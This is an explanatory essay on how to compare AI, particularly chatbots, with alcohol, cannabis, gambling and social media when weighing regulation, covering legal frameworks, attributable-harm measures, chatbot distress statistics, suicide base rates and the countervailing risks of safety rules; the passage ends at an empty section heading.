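No American company needs a licence to start a social network, and no regulator examines a new feature before release. Most platforms set a minimum age of 13 because a 1998 privacy law makes them get a parent's consent before they collect younger children's data. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts can't treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Congress passed it to help online forums grow and to let websites remove offensive posts without becoming liable for the rest.

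Several states have tried to add age limits or parental consent rules for social media, and the industry group NetChoice has challenged many of them. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its parental consent law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

Since December 10, 2025, social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to keep anyone under 16 from holding an account, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. The government says the rule is meant to protect young people from harmful content and from features that keep them on their screens. In November 2025, Denmark's government announced a plan for a limit of 15, with exceptions when parents consent, and Malaysia's announced a limit of 16. France's National Assembly voted for a limit of 15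 in January 2026, and Canada's government has since proposed a limit in Bill C-34. These limits require companies to check ages, but not to show that their products are safe for older users.

In the United States, the pressure on social media companies has come mainly from lawsuits. *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (Jacqueline So, 2026) describes the case of a 20-year-old woman who blamed platforms for the addiction, depression and suicidal thoughts she suffered as a teenager. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta replied that nobody can trace a teenager's mental health problems to one app. The judge refused a new trial, and both companies appealed in July. A New Mexico verdict had gone against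 the industry the day before the Los Angeles verdict (*'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, Common Dreams, 2026).

A federal trial of claims by 29 states opened in August and ended within days, when Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Meta reached another settlement in October (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Settlements of this size may change how companies design their products, but they set no precedent, and higher courts have yet to rule on the legal theory behind the Los Angeles verdict.

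### The four side by side

| United States, late 2026 | Alcohol | Cannabis | Gambling | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 21 to buy | 21 in states with recreational sales; federal ban | 21 for most sports betting, often 18 for lotteries | None federally; 13 in most platforms' terms; some state limits |
| Licence to sell | Yes | Yes, from the state | Yes, from the state | No |
| Special taxes | Federal and state, by type of drink | State; no federal deductions for recreational sellers | State, from 6.75 to 51 percent of takings | No federal tax |
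| Advertising | Mostly the industry's own code | State limits, often strict | State limits, often mild | Few special limits |
| Product rules | Approved label, warning, safe additives | Batch tests; strength limits in some states | Tests that games are fair | Very few |
| Seller's liability | Bars, in many cases; makers, rarely | Little settled law | Rarely for addiction | Section 230 for posts; design claims on appeal |
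| What the seller must prove first | That the label is correct | Safety and efficacy to the FDA for a medicine; compliance for state sales | Honesty, and that games are fair | Nothing |
| Main official reason | Road deaths, health, orderly sales | Abuse and dependence | Crime and cheating | Children's safety and privacy |

The clearest mismatch is between the rules for alcohol and cannabis. Both drugs intoxicate, both can cause dependence, and adults use both mainly for pleasure. Under the Schedule I test, whiskey would count as having a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use as a drink. Yet a shop with a licence can sell whiskey to an adult, while selling marijuana to the same adult is a federal crime. From December 11 a shop may sell a can of strong beer but not a hemp drink with one milligram of THC. Countries that have legalized cannabis can also treat it more strictly than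 alcohol. Canada legalized it in 2018 but requires plain packaging and bars most promotion, while breweries advertise freely. In Quebec a person can buy wine at 18 but must wait until 21 to buy cannabis.

Responsibility for addiction varies just as much. The Los Angeles jury made two companies pay for designing products to hold a young user's attention. Casinos do much the same to adults and usually owe them nothing. The woman's age may explain part of this difference, but it can't explain why a bar that keeps serving a drunk may have to pay the person he injures, while a casino that keeps taking an addict's bets owes nothing to the family whose savings he lost.

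"Treat AI like alcohol" and "treat AI like cannabis" are different proposals, and "treat AI like other risky products" gives almost no guidance on which rules to apply. Even "treat AI like cannabis" could mean a federal ban, a state licence with batch testing, or the proof that the FDA requires for a new medicine.

### Products that carry speech

Alcohol is a physical good, and American governments may restrict goods almost as they please. Some counties still ban alcohol sales. When a brewer challenges an ordinary sales rule, courts usually uphold it unless the brewer shows that lawmakers could have had no rational reason for it.

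The First Amendment to the US Constitution reverses that burden for speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, a standard called strict scrutiny. Courts apply an intermediate standard to laws that burden speech for other reasons, such as noise limits. Rhode Island could have banned liquor itself, but in 1996 the Supreme Court struck down its ban on advertising liquor prices.

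In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games are speech, applied strict scrutiny, and found that the state had shown only a correlation between violent games and aggression. It also noted that California didn't restrict violent cartoons and let parents buy the games for their children. The majority thought these gaps suggested that the state wasn't really pursuing its stated aim.

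This is very close to a consistency test, and American judges have applied it to alcohol and gambling too. Federal law once banned beer labels from stating the beer's strength, to stop brewers from competing on it, but allowed spirits labels to state theirs. The Supreme Court struck that rule down in 1995. Four years later it struck down a ban on broadcasting casino advertisements, partly because the law exempted tribal casinos and was "so pierced by exemptions and inconsistencies" that it couldn't achieve its purpose. Inconsistency can make a rule illegal if the rule restricts speech, but for rules on ordinary goods it is usually only a reason to complain.

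Social media falls between the two. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform that chooses and arranges posts according to its own standards is engaging in expression, but it did not decide whether the same is true when an algorithm only follows each user's behavior. In 2025 the Court let Texas require age checks on pornography websites, because states may keep such material from children and the burden on adults was incidental. That ruling doesn't obviously extend to sites full of speech that children have a right to see. The plaintiffs in Los Angeles avoided much of this problem by challenging features such as endless scrolling rather than particular posts.

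Other countries protect speech differently. Australia's constitution protects only political communication, and only by implication, which left its parliament more room to legislate. Canada's Charter of Rights protects both expressing and receiving ideas. The law professor Michael Geist argues in *Government Has a Choice* that a ban on chatbots for children would conflict with it even more than a ban on social media would, since a teenager who asks a chatbot about a medical condition is exercising a right the Charter protects.

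American law has not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. When a mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, the company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot had said to him. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that stage of the case, and the parties later settled. Section 230 protection is also doubtful, because the company's own system writes the words.

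Two older lines of cases show how courts might treat errors by chatbots. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it distinguished earlier cases in which companies had to pay for errors in charts for pilots, because it saw a chart as a tool, like a compass, rather than as expression. A chatbot that discusses mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia, but one that looks at a photograph and answers "edible" is closer to the chart.

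Chatbots produce speech and beer doesn't, which may be a real difference under the consistency test. Anyone who relies on that difference has to accept it for video games and social media too. It also covers only part of what AI does. An AI system that empties a bank account or breaks into a company's network is taking action rather than speaking, and the First Amendment doesn't protect a person who does the same.

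### How to choose a comparator fairly

Suppose a legislator asks whether a company should need approval before it sells a companion chatbot to adults. Under the rules for slot machines, it would, because regulators examine each slot machine model first. Under the rules for beer, officials would approve only the label. Under those for recreational marijuana, federal law would forbid the sale, and under those for social media, the company could release the chatbot without approval. Comparing the chatbot with all four products makes it harder to choose a comparison for the answer it gives.

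The comparator should cause the harm named in the complaint, in roughly the same way. Slot machines are a good match for a worry about dependence on AI, since companies design both and can tune them to keep people using them. They are useless for a worry about bad medical advice, where the natural comparators are doctors, who need a licence, and health books, which don't. Tegmark's sandwich shop is a good comparator for a defect that customers can't see, but a poor one for bioweapons. Laboratories that hold dangerous germs are a much closer match for those, and in the United States they must register with the federal government. None of the four comparators in the table is much help with catastrophes.

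A rule for another product is a better guide to chatbots if it covers the same kind of user and use. Rules for children are a poor guide to rules for adults, and rules that protect users from themselves are a poor guide to protecting strangers. Use matters too, because an age limit on chatbots could take away help with schoolwork, a loss lawmakers didn't have to consider when setting the drinking age. Geist makes a similar point about social media, which many people treat as the obvious match for chatbots. A feed pushes other people's posts at a child, while a chatbot answers the child's own questions, often in private, and the company can adjust the answers to the child's age. Rules about what strangers may post, or who may see a child's profile, would not address most worries about chatbots.

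An argument for restricting AI is better tested against several comparators than against one. If they involve the same harm and the same kinds of users as AI, and all face a certain rule, the case for applying that rule to AI is fairly strong. For example, alcohol sellers, recreational marijuana sellers and casinos all need a licence and must turn away children. If the rules differ, as they do on liability for addiction, the difference is worth reporting, because current law then gives no clear answer and the argument has to rest on something else.

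The comparisons should include one that points against the argument being tested. A supporter of strict rules for companion chatbots should have to explain why video games, which also absorb teenagers for hours, face almost none in the United States. An opponent should have to explain why a slot machine needs approval. Sometimes the explanation will be good. The supporter might answer that games end and don't claim to love the player, but this also accepts that a chatbot needs no special rule if its conversations end and it doesn't claim to love the user.

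It helps to pick the comparators before looking up their rules, and to write down why each one fits. People who already know that beer needs no safety test, or that a sandwich shop needs an inspection, can easily decide that AI resembles whichever one supports their view.

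## Measuring AI harms on the same scale

After choosing comparators, we need to measure their harm and AI's in the same way. People who use a product also fall ill, lose money and die for reasons unconnected with it, so the test counts only attributable harm, meaning harm the product causes. Our World in Data (2026) gives the World Health Organization's (WHO) measure for alcohol, which is the share of a disease or injury that would disappear if nobody drank.

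Suppose a fraction p of the population drinks, and drinkers are RR times as likely as other people to die of some disease. The attributable fraction is then

AF = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)].

If 40 percent of people drink and drinking doubles the risk of dying from a disease, the attributable fraction (AF) is 0.4/1.4, or about 29 percent. Out of 10,000 deaths from the disease, about 5,700 are deaths of drinkers, but only about 2,900 would not have happened without alcohol. The formula assumes that drinking itself causes the extra risk. If drinkers also smoke more than other people, smoking caused some of those 2,900 deaths.

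### Five measures

Deaths are the most common measure, but a simple count treats a death at 20 like a death at 85 and leaves out people who are harmed but survive. Health statisticians therefore often use disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life, so dying 40 years early counts as 40 DALYs, and living for 10 years with an illness that statisticians weight at 0.2 counts as two.

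For alcohol, it hardly matters whether we count deaths or healthy years lost. WHO's *Alcohol* (2024) attributes 6.7 percent of men's deaths and 2.4 percent of women's to drinking. For healthy years lost, the shares are 6.9 and 2.0 percent, according to a WHO report quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Health Consequences of Alcohol Consumption*. The choice matters much more for gambling and cannabis, which seldom kill directly but can spoil many years of someone's life.

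Total harm also depends on how many people use a product. In *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) point out that alcohol is a much larger problem for society than cyanide, even though cyanide does more harm to a person who takes it. In 2019 roughly 2.5 billion people drank alcohol and it killed 2.6 million, or about one person for every 1,000 drinkers.

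Harm per hour is useful when people spend very different amounts of time on two products. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports the company's own average, which comes to at most 91 hours a year. If ChatGPT and a video game played for two hours a day each harmed one in 10,000 of their teenage users a year, ChatGPT would do at least eight times as much harm per hour. But the average doesn't show how many teenagers are heavy users. OpenAI also said that under 2 percent of teenagers chat for more than three hours at a stretch, and most of the harm may fall on them, just as most of alcohol's harm comes from heavy drinking.

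The last measure is harm to others. According to WHO, 298,000 people died in alcohol-related road crashes in 2019, and 156,000 of them died because of someone else's drinking. Anyone who thinks the state should protect people only from each other would start with the 156,000.

Three invented products show how the ranking can change with the measure:

| | Drink | Pill | Speedboat |
|---|---|---|---|
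| Users | 50 million | 1 million | 4 million |
| Hours of use per user a year | 500 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Deaths a year | 5,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Deaths per million users | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| Deaths per billion hours of use | 200 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Share of the dead who were not users | 20% | 0% | 60% |

The drink kills the most people, the pill is the most dangerous to take up, and the speedboat is the most dangerous to spend an afternoon on. A health minister dividing a budget would look at the drink first, while a parent would worry more about the pill. So the measure should fit the reason given for a restriction, and it should be the same for AI and the risk it is compared with.

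### Harm from the four comparators

Alcohol has the best evidence. Of the 2.6 million deaths attributed to alcohol in 2019, 1.6 million were from noncommunicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease, 700,000 from injuries and 300,000 from infectious diseases. WHO also estimates that 400 million people had an alcohol use disorder, including 209 million who were dependent. These figures draw on decades of research into how the risk of each disease rises with drinking, and researchers know how alcohol causes many of the diseases. WHO says that alcohol plays a causal role in more than 200 conditions but has enough evidence to quantify its effect on only 31. The figures are also getting old, since WHO's series still ended in 2019 when Our World in Data updated it in May 2026.

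Almost nobody dies of an overdose of cannabis alone. The UN estimates that roughly 240 million people use it each year, and perhaps one in 10 of them has a cannabis use disorder. The most serious suspected harm is psychosis. Marta Di Forti and colleagues (2019) compared psychiatric patients with other people in Europe and Brazil and found that daily users had about three times the odds of a psychotic disorder of people who had never used cannabis. The risk rises with frequency and strength, which would be expected if cannabis were the cause. But some people may use cannabis to cope with the first symptoms, and some genes may raise the chance of both cannabis use and psychosis. The evidence that cannabis harms some heavy users is fairly strong, but estimates of how many it harms are much less certain.

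*Multimodal Generative AI and Foundation Models for Behavioural Health in Online Gambling* (Samsel, Noaeen et al., 2025) puts disordered gambling at 1 to 3 percent of adults worldwide and 0.7 percent in the United Kingdom. Such figures depend heavily on the survey. When Britain's gambling regulator introduced a new survey, which most people fill in online, it got about 2.5 percent and warned against comparing this with earlier results.

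Estimating the deaths from gambling is harder. In a 2018 study by Anna Karlsson and Anders Håkansson, Swedish patients with a gambling disorder died by suicide at about 15 times the rate of the general population. Many of them also had depression or drank heavily, so gambling can't account for the whole difference. In a survey of Canadian teenagers that Samsel and colleagues cite, 17.4 percent of those who gambled online had severe problems, against 1.2 percent of those who gambled offline, but teenagers who already had a problem may have moved online. Better evidence comes from Australia, where gambling did less harm in places that restricted access to slot machines. This suggests that availability itself matters.

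Many surveys find that teenagers who spend hours a day on social media are more depressed than others, but unhappy teenagers may also go online more. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who stops. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to give up one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 US election and compared them with people who gave it up for only one. On a scale of happiness, anxiety and depression, those who left Facebook improved by 0.06 standard deviations more than the comparison group, and those who left Instagram by 0.04. The Facebook effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

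*Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges to estimate its effect on students. After Facebook arrived, students' mental health declined by about a fifth as much as it does when people lose a job. Both studies looked at adults. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. Social media could still seriously harm a minority of adolescents, since a small average effect can hide a large one among a few people.

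### The ranking that put alcohol first

Many people who say that alcohol is worse than illegal drugs rely on *Drug harms in the UK*, which David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published in The Lancet in 2010. Nutt, a psychiatrist, was the British government's chief drugs adviser until it dismissed him in 2009 for criticizing its policy. He then founded an independent committee, which met for a day to score 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm.

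Nine of these were harms to the user, such as overdose, damage to health, dependence and the loss of relationships. The other seven were harms to others, including injury, crime, family trouble and economic cost. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* explains that the committee gave the most harmful drug on each criterion 100 points and scored the rest between that and zero. The committee then weighted each criterion by its importance. Harm to users made up 46 percent of the final score and harm to others 54 percent.

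| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Methamphetamine followed with 33, powder cocaine with 27, tobacco with 26 and cannabis with 20. Ecstasy scored 9. Alcohol ranks first only because of its harm to others. On harm to users alone, it ranks fourth, behind crack, heroin and methamphetamine.

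Caulkins and colleagues argue that the totals mix two kinds of measurement, because the committee scored harm to users per person but mostly scored harm to others for society as a whole. The sedative GHB got 19 points, not far below tobacco's 26, although Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users. Tobacco and GHB had similar scores for harm to each user, so the difference in the number of users could affect only the scores for harm to others.

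They also object to turning the ranking into policy. Some of a drug's harms come from its legal status. Methamphetamine production, for example, causes pollution because people make the drug in crude, illegal laboratories. Alcohol's score depends partly on its being legal and widely used. A government needs to know how much harm a change in the rules would add or remove. The ranking also leaves out the benefits to users, and its weights are value judgments. The committee gave deaths directly from a drug, such as overdoses, 80 percent of the weight it gave deaths the drug causes indirectly, and no amount of data could show that 80 is the right number.

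Nutt replied that the ranking was imperfect but "good enough to be useful", Medical Xpress (2011) reported. He pointed out that governments already put each drug into a single class, so politicians are used to one overall judgment. Caulkins and colleagues stood by their criticism and said they would rather give lawmakers a table with a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one for current law and one for the proposed change.

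Other panels have broadly agreed on alcohol. In *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics*, German addiction doctors put it among the most harmful drugs, alongside heroin and cocaine, with cannabis in the middle. An American panel of 17 experts, three of them with personal experience of drug use, also ranked cannabis in the middle, according to Ohio State University's *US Drug Policy Does Not Align with Experts' Rankings of Drug Harms* (2026). Four of the five drugs the American panel rated least harmful are in Schedule I, the strictest legal category.

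This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most later panels used nearly the same criteria as Nutt's and consisted largely of addiction specialists. Drug users give different answers. *Differences between users’ and addiction medicine experts’ harm and benefit assessments* notes that most expert panels rank alcohol as the most harmful drug, while users in two earlier surveys rated cannabis the least harmful. The rankings are good evidence that drug laws don't follow the harm of the drugs. They are weaker evidence about which laws to change, and no evidence about AI, which no panel of this kind has scored.

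### What is known about chatbots

The largest set of figures on distress among chatbot users comes from the company that runs the most popular one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show certain signs in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
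| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The head counts assume 800 million weekly users, about the number at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* also reported that millions of people sent such messages each week. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once.

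None of these figures measures harm that ChatGPT caused. Many people think about suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, and in a government survey about 5 percent of American adults say they seriously considered it in the past year. Talking to ChatGPT may have made some of the 1.2 million worse and helped others. The third row comes closest to measuring harm from the product itself, because people have to use ChatGPT to grow attached to it, though a lonely person might otherwise have grown attached to something else.

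OpenAI also warns that its system flags some people by mistake, as any test for something rare will. Suppose one in 1,000 users is planning suicide in a given week, and a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. Among a million users, it would flag 900 correctly and 999 incorrectly. The company would report a rate of 0.19 percent when the true rate was 0.1 percent, and more than half of the people it flagged would not be planning suicide. The detector could also miss people who hide their distress.

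OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates of distress. Outside researchers cannot repeat the estimates because they can't see the conversations.

Studies of dependence and loneliness are more direct but small and short. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, so perhaps the lonelier ones chatted more. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have been better off without it.

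Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of use. But a product can make someone feel better each evening and still leave them more alone after a year, as alcohol can. No one has yet published a trial long enough to find out whether chatbots do this.

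One reason there are few proven cases of chatbot addiction is that few AI researchers have looked for them. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences of 2025 and found 10 on threats to users' thinking or mental health, only two of them about addiction. They suggest that researchers prefer harms they can identify in a single answer, such as hate speech, to ones that build up over many conversations. Chalkidis and Søgaard themselves think that dependence on AI is a serious and neglected risk, and their keyword search will miss papers that use other words, as well as work that psychologists publish elsewhere. Even so, the shortage of proven cases is poor evidence that addiction is rare.

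Counts of deaths, such as the 16 on Wikipedia's list, are weaker still. A death gets onto such a list only if someone finds the conversations, connects them with the death and tells a journalist or a court. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend. If nobody had read those conversations, her death would look like any other suicide. The lists may also include deaths that had little to do with a chatbot.

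### The base-rate calculation

We can work out roughly how many suicides there would be among chatbot users if chatbots had no effect at all. Take a billion users and suppose that they die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, close to the world average. Then

1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000 suicides a year.

That is about 1,700 every week. Many of these people would have talked to a chatbot shortly before they died, and some would have told it what they were planning. So a newspaper could report a death like this every day even if chatbots had caused none of them.

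Suppose chatbots raise the suicide rate among their users by 1 percent, so that 90,900 die each year instead of 90,000. The 900 extra deaths would exceed the toll of many disasters that have led to new laws, but no one could tell which deaths were the extra ones. Chance alone would move the total by about 300 in either direction from year to year. The larger problem is that nobody knows what the total would have been without chatbots. If the users' ordinary suicide rate were 9.1 per 100,000 instead of 9, there would be 1,000 more deaths, enough to hide the whole effect. Suicide rates often change by more than that for other reasons, such as a recession.

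If chatbots lowered the rate by 1 percent, they would save 900 lives a year. The list of known deaths could look the same, since the people a chatbot dissuaded would still be alive and few of them would tell a reporter. So a list of 16 deaths is compatible with chatbots causing hundreds of deaths a year, having no effect, or preventing hundreds.

A randomized trial would not help much either. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group is about

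n = 16p / d²,

where p is the usual rate of the outcome and d is the change to detect. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a 1 percent change in a rate of 9 per 100,000, n is about 1.8 billion, so a one-year trial would need over 40 percent of the world's population. For a 10 percent change it would still need about 18 million people in each group.

The same arithmetic does set an upper limit on this harm. Even if chatbots caused every suicide among their users, which nobody believes, they would kill about one user in 11,000 a year, while alcohol kills about one drinker in 1,000. Suicides therefore don't undermine the claim that alcohol is deadlier per adult user. The limit is less useful for children, because very few of them die from drinking, and it doesn't cover other deaths, such as those from bad medical advice. It also isn't, by itself, a reason to reject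 a cheap safeguard, for the same reasons that the sheer size argument is a fallacy.

### Harms that can't be seen

Hansson uses three imaginary chemicals to explain why some harms are easy to see and others are not. Each gives cancer to about five extra people per 1,000 exposed, but the cancers differ in how common they already are.

| Chemical | Disease | Usual rate | Rate after exposure | Who can detect the harm |
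|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A rare liver cancer | Almost 0 | 0.5% | A doctor, from single patients |
| B | Leukemia | 1.0% | 1.5% | Statisticians, though they can't say which patients are victims |
| C | Lung cancer | 10.0% | 10.5% | Nobody, because chance could explain the difference |

All three chemicals do the same amount of harm. A government that acts only on proven victims would ban A, might restrict B and would leave C on the market.

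Some of AI's harms resemble those of chemical A. In 2025, American doctors described a man of 60 who had replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning, which had become so rare that the doctors could trace the cause from one patient. When an AI agent breaks into a company's network, investigators can often trace the break-in too. Delusions encouraged by a chatbot may be more like the harms of B, if psychiatrists can compare large groups of users and non-users. Any small effect of AI on suicide is like the harms of C, because suicide already has so many other causes. Single cases will therefore make the first kind of harm look more important than the others, whatever their true sizes.

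As a rule of thumb, Hansson says, studies can reliably detect only risks that raise the usual rate by about 10 percent or more. Among a billion chatbot users, a 10 percent increase would be 9,000 additional suicides a year, so chatbots could cause several thousand deaths a year without any study finding an effect. Hansson recommends that scientists study how a harm comes about, which for chatbots would mean testing how a system answers people who describe suicidal thoughts. He also recommends that regulators build in a safety margin. How large it should be is a question for the precautionary principle.

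Researchers can already study how the harm comes about. When a chatbot encourages a user to die, the transcript is evidence of a fault, even though it doesn't show how many people the fault has killed. An engineer who finds a broken switch in one heater doesn't need national fire statistics to know that the maker should fix it. Clinicians working for OpenAI judged that a new version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, gave 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. This figure doesn't show whether the new model saved lives, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time across the sensitive topics they rated. But anyone with access to both models could repeat the test, while outsiders couldn't repeat the company's estimates of how many users are in distress.

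### Common errors

Mixing totals with rates is probably the most common error. Between October 2025 and February 2026, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 800 million to 900 million. At a constant rate of 0.15 percent, the number of users with signs of suicidal planning would have risen from 1.2 million to 1.35 million. A critic could correctly report an increase of 150,000, and the company could correctly report no change in the rate. The total is better for estimating how many counselors a country needs, and the rate is better for judging whether the product has become more dangerous.

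People also compare old and new products without accounting for how long each has been in use. Many of the people who died of alcohol-related cancer in 2019 had been drinking for decades. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so any harm that takes 10 years to develop can't have shown up yet. Chatbots also change, whereas the alcohol in beer is the same substance it was in 1950. GPT-4o's successors may be more or less harmful than a study of GPT-4o suggests. It is fairer to compare today's chatbots with an older product in its early years, or to compare only harms that appear quickly, such as accidents and acute distress.

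The last error is to compare counted harm with suspected harm. WHO arrived at 2.6 million alcohol deaths by estimating the fraction of deaths from each disease that drinking caused and multiplying it by the total for that disease. A newspaper list of people who "died of alcohol" would miss nearly all of the 401,000 who died of cancers that drinking caused. Comparing the 2.6 million with Wikipedia's 16 deaths linked to chatbots therefore compares an estimate of all deaths with a list of the ones that reporters heard about. Supporters of restriction make the opposite mistake when they compare the 1.2 million users a week who show signs of distress with the number of people who die in car crashes. Both figures should be estimates of attributable harm, or both should be lists of known cases. Nobody has yet produced an estimate of attributable deaths for chatbots.

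## Counting the risks that a restriction creates

Even a good estimate of the harm a product causes doesn't show how much good a restriction would do, because restrictions can cause harm too. Suppose a government closes a dangerous beach and the swimmers move to a nearby river. If as many people drown in the river as would have drowned at the beach, the closure has saved no lives. So before deciding whether AI and the risk it's compared to deserve the same rules, we need to estimate the effects of those rules.

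Graham and Wiener (1995) gave the standard account of this problem in *Risk vs. Risk*. They call the danger that a restriction aims to reduce the "target risk" and weigh it against the "countervailing risks" that the restriction creates. Closing the beach reduces the target risk of drowning there and adds the countervailing risk of drowning in the river.

### Four kinds of side effect

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new risk is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

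| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of risk | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| Different kind of risk | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

The river is an example of a risk offset. Another is the American ban on cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that officials suspected of causing cancer. People who wanted sweet drinks without sugar turned to saccharin, which then came under the same suspicion. Later research found little evidence that either sweetener causes cancer in people, so the ban may have done no good.

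Putting less chlorine in drinking water is a risk substitution, because it replaces one risk with another for the same people. Chlorine may raise the risk of cancer, but it also kills the germs that cause cholera and other diseases. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996), a book review, reports the book's conclusion that the increase in waterborne disease would probably outweigh the cancers avoided.

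Recycling car batteries can be a risk transfer. It keeps lead away from the general public but exposes people who work at or live near the smelters. Fuel economy rules can cause a risk transformation. They reduce air pollution for everyone, but carmakers may comply by building smaller cars, which protect their occupants less in a crash.

Rules for AI could have similar effects. If liability for conversations about suicide makes companies cut off distressed users, as Techdirt predicted, the result could be a risk offset. If a law meant to protect children from chatbots makes every adult prove their age, thieves may steal the identity documents that companies collect. That would be a risk transformation, from self-harm among children to fraud against adults.

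Regulators often overlook these effects because somebody else is responsible for them. After September 11, 2001, the US government tightened airport security. *The Unintended Consequences of Safety Regulation* (Abdukadirov 2013), a study from a market-oriented research center, reports that the resulting delays led about 6 percent of passengers to drive instead. Driving is about nine times as deadly per mile as flying. The study cites an estimate that the hassle of flying led to more than 100 additional road deaths in the last three months of 2002. The new security agency's job was to protect planes, so it had little reason to count road deaths.

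Graham and Wiener add that the people who bear a countervailing risk often have no say in the decision. A community that campaigns against a waste incinerator may only move it to a poorer one with less political influence. With AI, parents who have lost a child after conversations with a chatbot can testify before a legislature, but the people a chatbot would have helped in the future don't know who they are.

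### Trading one risk for another, or reducing both

Airbags show that a safety rule can do more good than harm and still need changing. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, compares the side effects of regulation with those of medicine ("iatrogenic" means caused by treatment). He gives the government's figures from the introduction of airbags in the 1980s to early 1997:

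| | People saved | People killed | Saved for each one killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's side | 1,500 | 19 drivers | 79 |
| Passenger's side | 164 | 32 children | 5 |

Passenger airbags are the hard case because the early ones inflated with enough force to stop an unbelted man, which could kill a child. Abdukadirov cites a study which found that airbags cut deaths among adults by 24 percent but raised deaths among children under 10 by 34 percent. If the adults would have lived another 35 years on average and the children another 70, passenger airbags saved about 5,700 years of life and took about 2,200. The ratio of benefit to harm is about five to one in lives but less than three to one in years of life.

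Graham and Wiener picture such choices as a curve, which they call the risk protection frontier. One axis shows protection against the target risk, here the deaths of adults in crashes. The other shows protection against the countervailing risk, here the deaths of children from airbags. The curve joins the best combinations that current technology allows. A regulator on this curve can choose powerful airbags, which save more adults but kill more children, or weaker ones, which kill fewer children but save fewer adults.

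A "smart" airbag that adjusts its inflation to the speed of the crash or the size of the passenger can save more adults and also kill fewer children, which improves on the old trade-off between the two. Wiener calls such improvements "risk-superior". They take time and money to develop, and trading one risk for another may be the best option in the meantime. A simpler way to protect children was to seat them in the back, as France and Germany required, since they are safer there even in cars without airbags.

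Surgery went through a similar change in the 19th century. Between 25 and 60 percent of civilian amputations in Britain ended in death from infection, so surgeons struggled to decide which patients should have one. Then Joseph Lister began treating wounds with antiseptics, and in one hospital the death rate after amputation fell from 45 to 15 percent. Operating on fewer people would also have prevented infections, but it would have left more people with gangrene.

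The same distinction applies to chatbots. Suppose a company ends a conversation and shows a crisis-line number whenever a detector finds signs of suicidal thoughts. Making the detector more sensitive will catch more people in danger, but it will also cut off more people who only wanted to talk about a bad day. Changing the sensitivity moves the company along the curve. A more accurate detector, or a chatbot that keeps talking helpfully while it offers the number, would move the curve outward. Anyone who proposes or opposes a rule should say whether a better design could avoid the trade-off.

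### Benefits that analysts leave out

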